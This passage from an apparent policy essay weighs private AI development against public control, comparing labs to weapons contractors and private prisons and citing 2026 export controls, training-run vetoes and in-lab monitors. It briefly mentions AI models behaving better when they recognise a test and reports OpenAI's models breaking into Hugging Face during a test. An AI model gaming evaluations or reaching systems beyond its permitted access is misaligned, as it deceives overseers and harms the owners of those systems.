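The comparison with weapons is weaker for alignment than for capabilities, because an AI model, unlike a missile, can recognise a test and behave better during it. Shleifer admits that a private weapons contractor might invest less in secrecy than the government would like, but thinks the better design may justify that risk. This trade-off is less attractive for AI, because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole product.

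Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to seize the AI companies. Even if he is right about the danger, Hart and colleagues' argument would not require the state to own the companies that design AI, since they separate making weapons from commanding them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control and observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

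The armed forces argument depends on the government's power to act on suspicion alone. In June 2026, the US government used a similar power over a company it did not own. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), a business partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone.

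The government lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks later, and neither side explained what technical changes had led it to do so. Anthropic had called the flaw narrow and argued that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order prevented serious harm. The order does show that a state can act quickly on a suspicion without owning the company, though in this case it acted only after hundreds of millions of people had access.

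Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks more like a private army refusing an order. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the military was already running Claude in its classified systems when Anthropic pressed for formal limits on its use. But Anthropic wanted restrictions, not a larger payment, and the military could turn to other developers. Anthropic would have had a much stronger bargaining position if no other company had a comparable model.

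The foreign policy argument is about the cost of paying a contractor to change course. It applies mainly where the government is a developer's customer, since a legislature can change the rules without paying the developer. But legislation is slow, and a public owner could change course by giving an instruction.

### Private invention with public control

These comparisons suggest that companies should invent and train models while public officials make the most dangerous decisions. Private prisons already divide the work partly this way. Hart and colleagues note that American law keeps private companies from deciding punishments, and that public employees are usually present to make decisions that could affect how severe a punishment is. The Nashville contract required three government employees to be on site permanently.

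Some developers now support a version of this. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training runs and releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A company could still sell the new model during the wait, so it would keep most of the reward for invention. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories.

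The main difficulty is separating invention from risky decisions. Officials can decide whether to release a finished model, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about release. To prevent that kind of accident, officials would need a say in how researchers train models, connect them to networks and use them internally. The more of these decisions need approval, the fewer residual control rights the company keeps, and the closer its incentive to innovate comes to a public manager's.

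A veto may also affect commercial decisions that have little to do with safety. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". A company that cannot predict who will be allowed to buy its next model has less reason to invest in improving it.

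Officials would also depend on the company for information. At the Elizabeth detention centre, ESMOR withheld information from the officials on site and encouraged the government to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. Monitors inside an AI laboratory would need direct access to its records and an employer that resisted such pressure. They would also have to understand the research well enough to ask for the right records, so the government would compete with the companies for the same scarce researchers.

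Government approval could even make a company less cautious. After the June dispute, the Commerce Secretary said his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If such a model later caused harm, its developer could cite the approval in court and in public. It might then bear a smaller share of the damage, even though it knew more about the model than the officials who approved it.
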